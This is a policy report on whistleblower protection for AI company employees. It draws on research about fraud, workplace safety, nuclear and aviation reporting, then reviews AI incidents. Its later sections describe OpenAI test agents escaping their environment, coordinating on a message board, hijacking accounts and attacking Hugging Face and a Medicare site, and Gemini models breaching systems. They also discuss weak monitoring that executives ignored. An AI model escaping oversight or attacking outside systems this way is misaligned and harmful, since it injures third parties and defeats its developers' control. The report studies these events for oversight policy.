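| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, and more than twice as many as the SEC. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to the effort needed to get information. An employee may come across a fraud during her normal work, while an outsider has to go looking for it.

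The figures may understate what employees contributed. The method credits whoever first exposed the fraud, so for Enron it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the journalist gets the credit. The sample also includes only detected frauds, so it cannot show what share of all frauds come to light through employees.

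The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of public companies new protection against retaliation in July 2002. The share of corporate frauds that employees detected then fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had any effect.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that a statute alone won't make people speak up. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which necessarily lowered the combined share of everyone else. Leaving out the frauds that auditors exposed, the employees' share was 19% before the law and 17% after it. The data also end in 2004, when the protection was about two years old.

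Of the 27 employee whistleblowers in the sample, ten concealed their identity. Among the other 17, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties for speaking up. Dyck and colleagues suggest that protecting a whistleblower's current job may be a small benefit compared with the ostracism whistleblowers face, and no benefit if the fraud bankrupts the employer.

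### The case for and against rewards

Some American laws pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. The False Claims Act lets a person who knows of a fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf (a *qui tam* suit) and keep 15–30% of the money recovered.

Rewards for whistleblowers are especially common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. The difference remained after they accounted for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. Frivolous suits were also less common in health care, which counts against the worry that rewards attract baseless claims. But health care may differ from other industries in unmeasured ways.

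Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used a stronger design. Between 1994 and 2012, three appeals court decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain in some parts of the country but not in others. Using more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits, they compared the changes in the affected courts with those elsewhere:

- Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits.
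- The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit.
- The share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%.
- The share of whistleblowers who had first raised the matter inside the company did not fall.

If larger rewards had mainly attracted bad claims, the department would probably have rejected more of them quickly. The finding on internal reports is less certain, because the data include only people who eventually sued, not those who told a manager and went no further.

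Dey and colleagues also compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and position, estimating each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood. By this measure, the whistleblowers earned $5,500–6,500 less a year, even ten years later. Their expected reward was about $140,000, more than 20 years of that loss. The true loss may be much higher, because a whistleblower who lost half her salary and stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing.

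Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who compared companies subject to state reward laws with other companies and concluded that such laws can also help deter fraud. *Qui tam* suits recovered more than $9 billion from 1996 through 2005, according to *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, which also notes complaints that the rewards are "excessive".

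Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers a reward, and the False Claims Act would be a poor model for one. It pays whistleblowers a share of recovered money, but there is no money to recover when a warning prevents a disaster. Even if California paid an employee 15–30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the reward would be only $150,000–300,000, less than the engineer in the earlier pay example would lose in six or seven months without work.

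Paying whistleblowers a share of the proceeds also gives them a reason to wait, because the government's losses, and so the potential reward, grow while a fraud continues. Waiting is much worse when the problem is a dangerous model. To prove that they made the discovery, whistleblowers hoping for a reward may also copy more documents than a regulator needs, and those copies could contain sensitive details.

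A fixed payment for an early and useful warning would remove the reason to wait, but officials would have to decide which warnings were useful. It may be better to start by reducing what whistleblowers lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, workers filed more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. Unemployment benefits would replace very little of an AI researcher's pay, but a fund that paid her legal fees and part of her salary during a dispute might have a similar effect.

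### Hotlines inside companies

Most of this research concerns people who went outside the company. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly two million reports that employees and others made to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 public companies. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Workplace safety was the subject of 8.1%, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the reason Congress had required public companies to have such systems.

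Companies that received more hotline reports went on to have fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. In an earlier version of the research, reported in NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018), companies with high hotline use had 6.9% fewer significant lawsuits over three years than similar companies with low use, and their settlements were 20.4% smaller.

NAVEX Global sells hotlines and supplied the data, so it has an interest in the result. The result is also only a correlation. A hotline may let managers fix problems before anyone sues, but well-run companies may have both fewer lawsuits and employees more willing to report. The researchers could not read the text of the reports, so they could not check how serious the problems were.

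The study still gives a reason to be suspicious of a hotline that receives few reports. The computer industry received 5.55 reports per 1,000 employees, compared with 26.01 at utilities. If an AI company's anonymous channel receives nothing in its first year, its directors should ask whether employees know about the channel and trust it, rather than assume that they have no concerns.

### What companies do after a complaint

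*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that after employees made allegations against their companies, those companies reduced their financial misreporting and became less aggressive in avoiding tax, compared with similar companies. The improvement lasted for at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. The sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees had complained to the Labor Department of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*.

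The sample leaves out whistleblowers who never complained of retaliation, including those whose employers listened. A company facing a complaint may also have had other reasons to improve, such as new managers or an investigation already under way. But the result suggests that a complaint can benefit the public even if the worker loses her case.

Whistleblowers also seem to strengthen regulators' cases. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) found that whistleblower involvement was associated with higher penalties and with longer prison sentences for guilty executives. But whistleblowers may come forward more often in the worst cases, which would produce the same pattern.

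### Protection and workplace injuries

Research on injuries is closer to the problem of dangerous AI, because safety complaints are meant to prevent physical harm. The most useful study is *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022).

From the 1970s, courts in most American states created an exception to at-will employment. It let workers sue if firing them went against public policy, for example because they had reported a violation or claimed compensation for an injury. Fifteen states had this exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Because states adopted it at different times, Johnson and colleagues compared injury rates in states that had just adopted it with rates in states that had not. They found that the exception reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%, starting the year after adoption.

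Whistleblower statutes passed by legislatures had less effect than the court-made exception. Johnson and colleagues found some evidence that the statutes reduced injuries, but the result depended on their method of analysis. The effect was larger where the penalties were larger. This makes sense, because workers could win punitive damages under the court-made exception, while the federal workplace safety law imposes no fine on an employer that retaliates.

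California was the first state to adopt the court-made rule. On this evidence, that older rule may deter retaliation more than SB 53's employee section, which has no penalty of its own.

The study cannot fully separate the effects of whistleblowing from those of compensation claims, because the exception protected both. Some of the improvement may have come from employers who wanted to avoid paying injured workers. AI companies face no similar pressure over most AI risks, because the victims would usually be people outside the company.

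Several more recent studies also link protection for people who speak up with safer workplaces:

- *Does Whistleblowing Protection Save Lives?* covers companies in 60 countries from 2003 to 2023. It associates stronger protection with injury rates about 23% below the average, although countries with strong whistleblower laws may also differ in other ways.
- Bozos and colleagues, in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, studied state laws that protect people from lawsuits meant to silence them. Injuries fell at workplaces in states that adopted such laws, compared with the same companies' workplaces in other states.
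- Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, point out that employees often do not know about regulators' whistleblower programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate. They found that press releases about enforcement brought in more tips, which led to more inspections and fewer injuries.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* examined state laws that limited what nondisclosure agreements could cover. In those states, whistleblowers prompted more inspections, inspectors found more violations, and injuries fell at the inspected sites. These findings support the case for restricting contracts like the ones OpenAI used in 2024.

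But injuries rose at the same companies' sites in states that had not changed their law. Companies may have moved dangerous work to sites where employees were less free to speak, or cut safety spending there. If so, comparisons between a company's sites, including the one by Bozos and colleagues, could overstate the benefit. An AI company could similarly give its riskiest tests to contractors or staff abroad, who have little or no protection under SB 53.

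### Complaints to the Labor Department

A law can deter retaliation only if employers expect workers to win some of their cases. The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, Gitau and colleagues report, citing a 2010 statement by Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the law's whistleblower section. Many workers lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company rather than for the public company itself.

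The law professor Richard Moberly studied the department's decisions from the first three years. Workers won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of appeals. He concluded that officials had read the law too strictly and sometimes misapplied it.

Congress extended the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to employees of public companies' subsidiaries after eight years, in 2010. After twelve years, the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors. California's exclusion of contractors and the federal AI bill's doubtful coverage of outside evaluators could leave similar gaps that take as long to correct, and AI companies may change a great deal in that time.

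OSHA now enforces 25 whistleblower laws, according to its *Quicktakes* (2026). It receives thousands of complaints a year, but in recent years its investigators have found in the worker's favour in a few per cent of cases at most. Many more cases have ended in a settlement.

The laws may be working despite the low success rate. Filing a complaint is free, so some complaints will be weak, and companies have good reason to settle the strong ones. The statistics also omit the best result, which is an employer deciding not to retaliate. But an employee who sees the low rate before she speaks up may decide to stay silent.

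### Reports about nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a programme for handling reports it calls allegations. It receives a few hundred in a typical year. Workers can phone, write, or talk to one of the inspectors the agency stations at every operating plant.

A panel of NRC managers and specialists then decides how to handle the concern. The agency may send its own inspectors or ask the plant's owner to investigate and report back. Before asking the owner, it considers whether a description of the technical problem would identify the worker, and whether the managers who would investigate are the people she has accused. If it does ask the owner, it describes the problem without naming her. When the investigation is finished, the agency writes to tell her what it found.

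The NRC generally keeps a worker's name from her employer, but it may have to reveal her identity to deal with an immediate danger or comply with a court order. If she wants it to investigate retaliation against her, it almost always has to name her.

When one plant's problem could affect others, the agency can send all of them a notice that describes the fault without naming the source. It withholds details of security weaknesses from the public, and it may tell even the worker who reported one very little about the outcome. AI regulators could do the same for flaws in how model weights are protected.

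The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut shows how the recipient of a whistleblower's report can help and how one can fail. Dyck and colleagues include the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, among the cases they attribute to an employee. In the early 1990s an engineer, George Galatis, noticed that during refuelling the plant moved all of the reactor's hot fuel into a cooling pool at once. The safety analysis behind the plant's licence did not allow it to do this routinely.

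He spent years raising the matter inside the company before he went to the NRC. Some NRC staff had known about the practice and had not stopped it. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in 1996. The NRC kept Millstone's reactors closed until it was satisfied with their safety, and one never reopened. In 1997 it fined the company $2.1 million, a record at the time.

Galatis could compare what the plant did with what its licence permitted. The NRC had the expertise to check his claim and the power to keep the reactors shut, yet it acted firmly only after the matter became public. An employee of an AI company usually has no licence to compare the company's conduct with, and California's officials have no power comparable to the NRC's.

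### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

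The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a reporting system, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The system has received more than 1.5 million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and in recent years it has often received around 100,000 a year.

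NASA handles a report as follows:

1. The pilot describes what happened on a form. She writes her name and telephone number on a separate strip.
2. At least two analysts read the report. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can remove it. They may telephone the pilot with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back to her as proof that she filed the report. It keeps no record of her name.
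4. The analysts remove or blur other details that could identify her, such as the airline and the exact date. NASA can then put the account in a public database or in its monthly safety newsletter.

The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported the event within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the name of the person who filed them. NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone whose report it agreed to protect.

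NASA does not verify most reports made to the system, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs. The system also differs from whistleblowing, because most people who use it are describing their own mistakes or hazards they encountered rather than accusing an employer that wants to keep the matter quiet.

### From crimes and crashes to AI dangers

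The research on fraud concerns past events. Investigators can compare invoices and bank records with the company's accounts, and the law on fraud is well settled. Some reports about AI are similar. If a company says it ran a test and an employee knows it did not, the Attorney General can demand the test record. The fraud studies give good reason to expect that protected employees will expose some lies of this kind.

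Many of the most serious warnings about AI are forecasts. When an AI company employee reports that a model could escape its developer's control, an official cannot settle the question by checking the company's records, and competent experts may disagree. If the company fixes the problem and nothing happens, nobody will know whether the employee prevented a disaster or was mistaken. Researchers could later count the employees who made reports and the companies that changed their plans, but they would struggle to measure how much harm the reports prevented.

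Workplace hazards lie in between. An unguarded saw is dangerous before it injures anyone, but inspectors have seen thousands of saws and know how often they cause injuries. Few agencies have comparable experience with frontier models. OSHA already knows what to look for when it receives a useful tip, so studies of its inspections probably show more benefit than an AI regulator would achieve in its first years.

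Aviation reports are also anonymous partly because there are thousands of similar flights, whereas there are so few frontier AI developers that the company in a report would be easier to identify. NASA can publish a confusing runway layout without helping anyone attack an airport, but an account of how an AI agent escaped its test environment could help somebody repeat the escape.

An AI version of NASA's system would therefore have to publish less and wait longer. It could alert other developers privately and give them time to fix the same weakness before publishing a general account. It would be most useful for accidents that hurt nobody, which SB 53 mostly does not require companies to report. Employees would have less reason to fear using it if it collected lessons without assigning blame, but that would also make it a poor place to report a company that was deliberately hiding a danger.

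## What AI insiders can add to public reports

Five incidents at AI companies allow a rough test of whether employees reveal what company reports leave out. In 2024, insiders exposed an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India and a hacker's intrusion at OpenAI. The other three incidents became public in 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect. In those, AI agents attacked Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare website, and Google's Gemini models attacked other computer systems.

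The five cases are not a random sample, because an incident that no employee disclosed and no outsider noticed cannot appear on any list.

### A test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot on users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times he had heard at OpenAI that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. Some of his colleagues believed the chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He added that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop a wider release.

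In the article, which the NZ Herald republished, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

Some signs of the test had been public for more than a year. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described users' complaints during the test, and Fortune (2023) reported that people in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot months before it became notorious. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. Outsiders could therefore tell that an odd chatbot existed, but not which model it used or whether anyone had approved it.

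Later reporting supported Kokotajlo. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. OpenAI's directors did not know about the test. A passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16* describes an employee taking one director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a meeting to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also states that he did not tell them.

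These accounts agree, but they may rely on some of the same former insiders, so they are not three independent confirmations.

Microsoft says in a published statement on its safety practices that the joint board reviews models before their "first release or downstream deployment" and that the board reviewed GPT-4. The claim about GPT-4 can be true if the board reviewed the model before its general release, but a reader would still not learn what happened in India.

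No law required either company to report the test in 2022, and skipping a voluntary review broke no law that an employee could have cited. Today an employee could report a skipped review if a large developer had promised it in its published framework. But a framework binds only the developer that adopts it, so OpenAI's promise would not bind Microsoft. GPT-4 was also probably too small to count as a frontier model under the Act.

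### The intrusion of 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI.

Two people who knew about the incident described it anonymously to the New York Times, which published its article in July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), and Fortune (2024) repeated the main facts from the Times. OpenAI's spokeswoman did not dispute the intrusion in her published comments.

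According to the two insiders, the executives had stayed silent because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they took the hacker for a private person without known links to any other country's government. The first reason is understandable, but the second is weaker, since the FBI is much better placed than an AI company to find out whether a hacker works for a foreign state.

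Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose later dismissal is described above, had responded to the breach with a memo to OpenAI's directors. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said that it appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his dismissal.

Everyone at the April meeting knew about the intrusion, but the news took more than a year to become public. Many employees may have agreed that it was minor. Others may have worried about their confidentiality agreements. The article appeared two months after the scandal over OpenAI's exit contracts, which suggests that such worries may have played a part.

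SB 53 would not require a company to report a similar intrusion today, because the hacker took no model weights and nobody was hurt. A covered employee who reported it to the Attorney General would have to explain how stolen forum posts could lead to a catastrophe, unless the company had also broken a security promise in its framework. The federal bill fits the case much better, because she could report the intrusion to the FBI as an AI security vulnerability.

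### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of the five, because information about it came from so many sources. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no safeguards. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, revealed these exchanges in an article that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

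The public learned the main facts in this order:

| Fact | Where it came from | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face with an AI agent | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI | 21 July |
| An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet | OpenAI's technical report | 26 August |
| About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack | Outside investigators with access to the logs | 26 August |
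| Employees had warned executives about weak monitoring | OpenAI employees, through the press | 29 September |
| Agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts in May and used them to probe the site | An independent researcher | September |

KQED and Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* both report that the victim was the first to speak about the hack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) gives the date of the article about the warnings.

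Employees supplied only one row of the table, but nobody else was likely to supply it. Hugging Face could not read OpenAI's email, and the investigators were studying how the agents behaved. OpenAI did admit in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). Sabin (2026) wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. But missing a signal in the logs is a different failure from executives reading a warning and setting it aside. According to Constantin, the House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, sent on 31 August, had not mentioned the employees' warnings.

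OpenAI told the Times that it took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. It also acknowledged that it needed to move faster. The warnings do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, although the company's admission about early signals makes this more likely.

An employee who reported the attack after it began could not have stopped it. Metz and Stone write that the agents did much of their work within 13 hours. To be useful, a report had to come between late May, when OpenAI's team saw the models reach the internet, and mid-July. An official who heard about the problem then could at least have asked OpenAI what it had done about it.

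It is doubtful whether the law would have protected such a report, but the employee would have had a reasonable case. To be protected for warning of a catastrophic risk, she would have needed grounds to fear an event on SB 53's scale. She might have done better to report a suspected violation under California's general whistleblower law. The Attorney General's November lawsuit is partly about OpenAI's testing of dangerous models, and if the state's lawyers believe this conduct was illegal, an employee could plausibly argue that she had reasonable cause to suspect the same. The employees who spoke to the Times had no such protection for doing so.

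The state did not think that OpenAI had to file an incident report. The Institute for Law & AI compared the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws and concluded that it was "far from clear" whether a report was required.

### The Medicare portal and the Gemini breaches

OpenAI's agents were also involved in an incident with an Australian government website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Koch et al. list it among the incidents that became public after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly knew about it for weeks before telling the Australian government.

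During those weeks, employees who knew about the incident could have warned the Australian government directly, but an employee in San Francisco would have been safer telling the Attorney General or a federal agency and asking them to pass on the warning. As with Hugging Face, SB 53 probably did not require the company to report the incident.

Google confirmed breaches by its Gemini models only after a press report. Such a report can begin with an employee, a victim or an outside researcher, and journalists often have good reason to hide the source. The studies of corporate fraud have the same problem when they credit a newspaper with a discovery, because the newspaper may have learned of the fraud from someone else. The Gemini case shows that publicity can make a company confirm an incident, but it is poor evidence of who is best at finding incidents.

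Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts themselves within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The two companies may have expected outsiders to start looking for such incidents.

| Incident | Who knew first | How the public learned | Did a law require a report? | Could an employee have reported it with protection? |
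|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Staff at Microsoft and OpenAI | A former employee, through the press | No | Not then; now only if it broke a published framework |
| OpenAI intrusion | OpenAI's executives, then all its staff | Two insiders, through the press | Apparently not | Not then; doubtful under SB 53; probably under the federal bill |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI staff saw early signs; the victim announced the attack | The victim, then OpenAI, investigators and employees | No, according to the state | Arguably, as a suspected violation |
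| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Public accounts in September 2026 | Probably not in California | Arguably, but not to Australian officials |
| Gemini breaches | Unclear | A press report, which Google confirmed | Probably not in California | Arguably, for staff in California |

Employees were the main source in two of the five cases and added important information in a third. In all three, they went to journalists. These cases suggest that insiders are a valuable source of information, but they do not yet show that whistleblower statutes help, because no known disclosure in the table went through a channel that the statutes protect. Employees may also have made confidential reports to the Attorney General that never became public.

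### What company filings contain

A regulator can also learn about dangers from the incident reports and internal-risk summaries that companies send to Cal OES. A company has the logs, the staff who ran the tests and the authority to question anyone involved. It can also describe how a problem developed over several months, which an employee who saw only part of it often can't do.

But these filings contain only what the company has noticed and judged to qualify. During the escape in late May, for example, OpenAI's team knew that models were reaching the internet, but nobody had been hurt. The next summary of internal risks might have mentioned the escape if the company thought it bore on catastrophic risk. The public cannot check, because the summaries are confidential.

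Chen reported that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This change would make filings more useful. If California also made companies report what they found, the hijacking of Hugging Face accounts in May would probably have to be reported, assuming that the company detected it. An employee who knew about an unreported case could then report a clear violation to the state. State recommendations published on 18 November also include continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

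Better monitoring could make some employee warnings unnecessary. Constantin reported that, according to OpenAI, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident through them. Any letter to an official would be much slower. However, OpenAI ran this test itself on an attack it had already studied, so the monitors may do less well against a new kind of escape. Somebody also has to act on the alert, and the two employees complained partly about people who did not.

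Outside readers can find some problems by comparing a company's documents. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and that wording in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders can argue about what the framework means, but an employee could say how the company understood it before the release and which safeguards were actually running.

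### What outside evaluators see

A third-party evaluator such as METR can examine a company's models without relying on the company's description of them. Its specialists have tested models from several developers, so they can tell an unusual result from a common one. They also have careers outside the company. The account of 1,200 agents sharing a message board took many hours of studying the logs, and no employee could have produced it from memory in a short report to a state official.

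The evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show it. In the Hugging Face case, the evaluator arrived after the damage, with a specific incident to investigate. According to Koch and his co-authors, Altman in September called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea." Such access might let evaluators notice problems earlier, but one that reads every test log may still never see an email in which an executive explains why the test cannot wait.

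Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. This is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, one of them its main contact with METR, matters for more than the researchers themselves. If staff become afraid to talk to an evaluator, the evaluator may keep its formal access but learn much less from it.

Researchers with no inside access have done surprisingly well at uncovering AI incidents. Reuters reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, published in The Straits Times, that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found traces of the May activity against Hugging Face that nobody had publicly described in full. He argues that OpenAI could have prevented the larger attack if it had caught this activity. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers who reviewed the evidence told Reuters that the probing went beyond OpenAI's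 description. Outside researchers depend on agents leaving traces on other organizations' systems. They would have found nothing if the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network and tampered with the company's own safeguards.

| Source | What it sees well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings to the state | The full logs, and how an incident developed | Events the company has not noticed, or thinks it need not report |
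| Evaluators with access | Technical evidence, compared with other developers' models | Internal decisions, and anything outside the agreed access |
| Researchers without access | Activity that reaches public or third-party systems | Everything that stays inside the company |
| Employees | Ignored warnings, skipped steps and the reasons for them | Other teams' work, and incidents the company has not detected |

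Employees are most useful when they report what managers knew and decided. They are less reliable on how an attack worked, which a good evaluator can establish in far more detail. A regulator with an employee's report could ask an evaluator to examine a particular week of logs, then compare the evaluator's findings with the company's filing.

### Leaked secrets and false alarms

The cases give some evidence that employees can inform the public without spreading secrets to rivals or hostile states, which critics of employee reporting most often fear. The insiders who revealed the 2023 intrusion said that a hacker had taken design details, but the article did not include those details. The employees who described the warnings before the Hugging Face attack did not need to explain how to break into anything.

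Many secrets are also at risk without any whistleblower. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to help find a way into its systems. One of them said it could have given him full access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A foreign intelligence agency might prefer to get secrets this way rather than rely on an engineer's report to the Attorney General.

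The objection is stronger when the company has not fixed the weakness. A public statement that a developer barely monitors its most capable models could attract people who want to exploit this. Security researchers usually tell the company privately and publish after it has fixed the flaw. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's chat logs on a compromised device. OpenAI fixed it and later acknowledged it publicly without giving details. Employees could do the same, and go to an official if the company does nothing.

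Another objection is that staff may mistake a disagreement for a danger. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made a version of this criticism in 2024, pointing out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article was about the test in India, which Microsoft denied. The rest was mostly about the company's culture and priorities. Kokotajlo also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, a figure many experts would reject.

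The complaint about India has held up better than a reader might have expected in 2024. Unlike the forecast, it concerned a fact that an official could check without sharing an employee's view of the future. The safety board's records would show whether it had approved the test.

However, an insider can report a true fact and still overestimate the danger. Some OpenAI employees feared that the 2023 intrusion showed how China might steal technology that could eventually threaten national security. The Times noted that studies at the time had found AI not significantly more dangerous than search engines, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thought the theft of her company's latest model would probably not do great harm. An official who received a warning in 2023 might have been right to fix the security problem calmly and treat the stolen design details as a minor loss.

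Employees also have other ways to press ordinary disagreements. Wiblin, who presents a podcast on AI risk, argues that companies respond to objections from staff because they are afraid of losing them. According to the New Yorker passages in *OpenAI #16*, executives in OpenAI's early years discussed getting rival governments to compete to fund it, but dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claims that he was not serious about the plan. Researchers who are hard to replace can win an argument like this without a statute, but junior employees and contractors usually cannot.

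### Missing records and partial views

Fear of reports may also make people write less down. A manager who expects her emails to reach the Attorney General might discuss a worrying test by phone instead, leaving later investigators with less evidence. The Times, for example, could confirm the warnings at OpenAI because the employees had put them in emails and the executives had replied in writing.

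No published study seems to have measured this effect at AI companies. Fear of an employer can also lead employees to destroy records. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages to persuade other directors that Altman should not run the company. He sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman, according to *OpenAI #16*. An employee who trusted the law to protect her would have less reason to send evidence that way.

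A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring developers to keep their safety test records for several years. SB 53 currently requires them to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but this requirement does not cover most test records. If the duty were wider, a manager who told her staff not to record a result would create a violation that they could report.

The last objection is that a few insiders know only part of what is happening at their company. Kokotajlo had heard about the test in India second-hand. At a large company, a researcher may know that one safeguard is switched off without knowing that another team has added a better one. Sometimes nobody inside notices the problem. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees did not realise the company's AI had caused malicious activity on RubyGems, a service that distributes software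 packages, until an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found it.

This limits what employee reporting can do and is a good reason not to rely on employee reports alone. But directors and executives also have partial views. In the Indian case, an ordinary employee knew something important that a member of OpenAI's board did not. An incomplete report can still be useful if the official who receives it treats it as a reason to ask questions and gives the company a chance to answer.

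### Do employees know and trust the channels?

None of this helps if employees do not know where they may safely report, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In interviews, some current and former staff of frontier companies said they know little about their employer's procedures and feel uncomfortable asking. One expected an official report to have subtle, indirect consequences more likely than dismissal. These remarks are believable, but people who agree to discuss whistleblowing may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

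The AI Whistleblower Initiative has designed a survey with Coventry University that could give a better answer. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about their concerns, the barriers to speaking up, which reporting channels exist and how companies evaluate concerns. The initiative plans to publish a report, but its survey page has no results.

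The survey tries to protect respondents by not requiring them to name an employer, and to keep out people who do not work at these companies by asking small factual questions that only an insider should be able to answer. A determined impostor might still get through. The survey page also promises "no metadata collection" in one place but describes monitoring metadata on survey completion in another, which may worry the cautious employees whose answers would be most valuable. Because people choose whether to take part, the results could show what some employees think but not what share of the workforce thinks it.

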